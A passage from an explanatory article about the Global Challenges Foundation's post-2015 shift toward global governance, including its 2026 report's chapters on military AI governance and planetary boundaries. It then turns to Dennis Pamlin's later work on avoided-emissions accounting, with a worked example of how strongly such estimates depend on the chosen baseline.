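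The chapter on AI is considerably narrower than the 2015 report's treatment of the subject. Denise Garcia, a professor of political science, writes about the governance of AI in military decisions. In the 2015 report, military AI was secondary to the intelligence explosion, the scenario that gave AI the highest figure in Pamlin's table. The chapter sets that scenario aside. Its subject suits a foundation that works on treaties and the UN, since states command armies and can sign agreements about them.

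### The Foundation turns to governance

After 2015 the Foundation put much of its effort into Szombatfalvy's original question of who could make global decisions. In November 2016 it launched A New Shape, a competition that offered $5 million in prizes for new models of global governance and ended with a ceremony in Stockholm in May 2018. Pamlin had proposed a specific body, a Global Risk Organisation, whereas the competition was open to designs from anyone in the world. One winner, Natalie Samarasinghe, now advises the Foundation.

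The Foundation's aims in 2026 sound more modest than a redesign of world politics. Jens Orback, a former Swedish minister, advises the Foundation on strategy. In *Forward*, the introduction to the latest report, he calls himself "a big fan of rules" because they protected him as the smallest child in the class (Orback, 2026). He wants countries to adapt the present system of cooperation, giving civil society a say in protecting ecosystems and states without nuclear weapons a say in reducing nuclear risk. He also describes a binding agreement on autonomous weapons as urgent, though complex and difficult.

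In the report, Johan Rockström, who also advised on the 2015 report, and Fatima Denton of the United Nations University write that humanity has breached seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which the Earth system stays stable. Existing law on the global commons mainly covers areas outside any state's territory, such as the high seas. Rockström and Denton describe proposals to extend the concept of the commons to ice sheets, forests and other systems that regulate the whole planet, many of which lie inside national borders. States guard their sovereignty, as Pamlin observed in 2015, so extending the concept may be no easier than founding a new organisation.

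The Global Challenges Foundation now publishes its risk report every two years, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025). The Foundation's executive director, Anja Olin-Pape, previously led its work on UN reform. In September 2026, the Foundation's *Organisation* page did not list Pamlin among the staff, board or advisers.

### Pamlin returns to solutions

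Pamlin seems to have moved on to other work. The short biography on his website does not mention the Foundation. It lists him as a senior adviser at RISE, the Swedish state-owned research institute, and a senior associate at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, with further posts at Renmin University in Beijing and the Confederation of Indian Industry. His projects, none of them explicitly about the end of civilisation, include public procurement that favours sustainable products, a platform for assessing global trends, and the effects of people's "digital twins".

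The work closest to what he did at WWF is a framework for measuring avoided emissions, which a speaker's biography also calls "climate positive". It estimates how much less a company's customers emit because they use its product, whereas an ordinary carbon account adds up the company's own emissions. The calculation subtracts the emissions that occur with the product from a baseline of those that would have occurred without it.

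Suppose a firm sells equipment on which customers make 1,000 video calls. Each call causes 10 kilograms of emissions, and a trip to the same meeting would have caused 2,000. If every call replaced a trip, the saving would be 1,990 tonnes. If only one call in five did, the saving would be 390 tonnes, because the other 800 calls would add emissions without replacing a trip. Any rebound effect would reduce the saving further.

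So the answer depends mostly on the baseline, which nobody can observe, and the company has an obvious interest in a high one. The equipment maker, the telecom operator and the employer who cancelled the flights could also each claim credit for the same 390 tonnes, and adding up their claims would count the saving three times. Pamlin's biography describes a wider ambition that includes companies' and cities' positive effects on water, health and poverty, which have no common unit like the tonne of CO2 in which to add them up.
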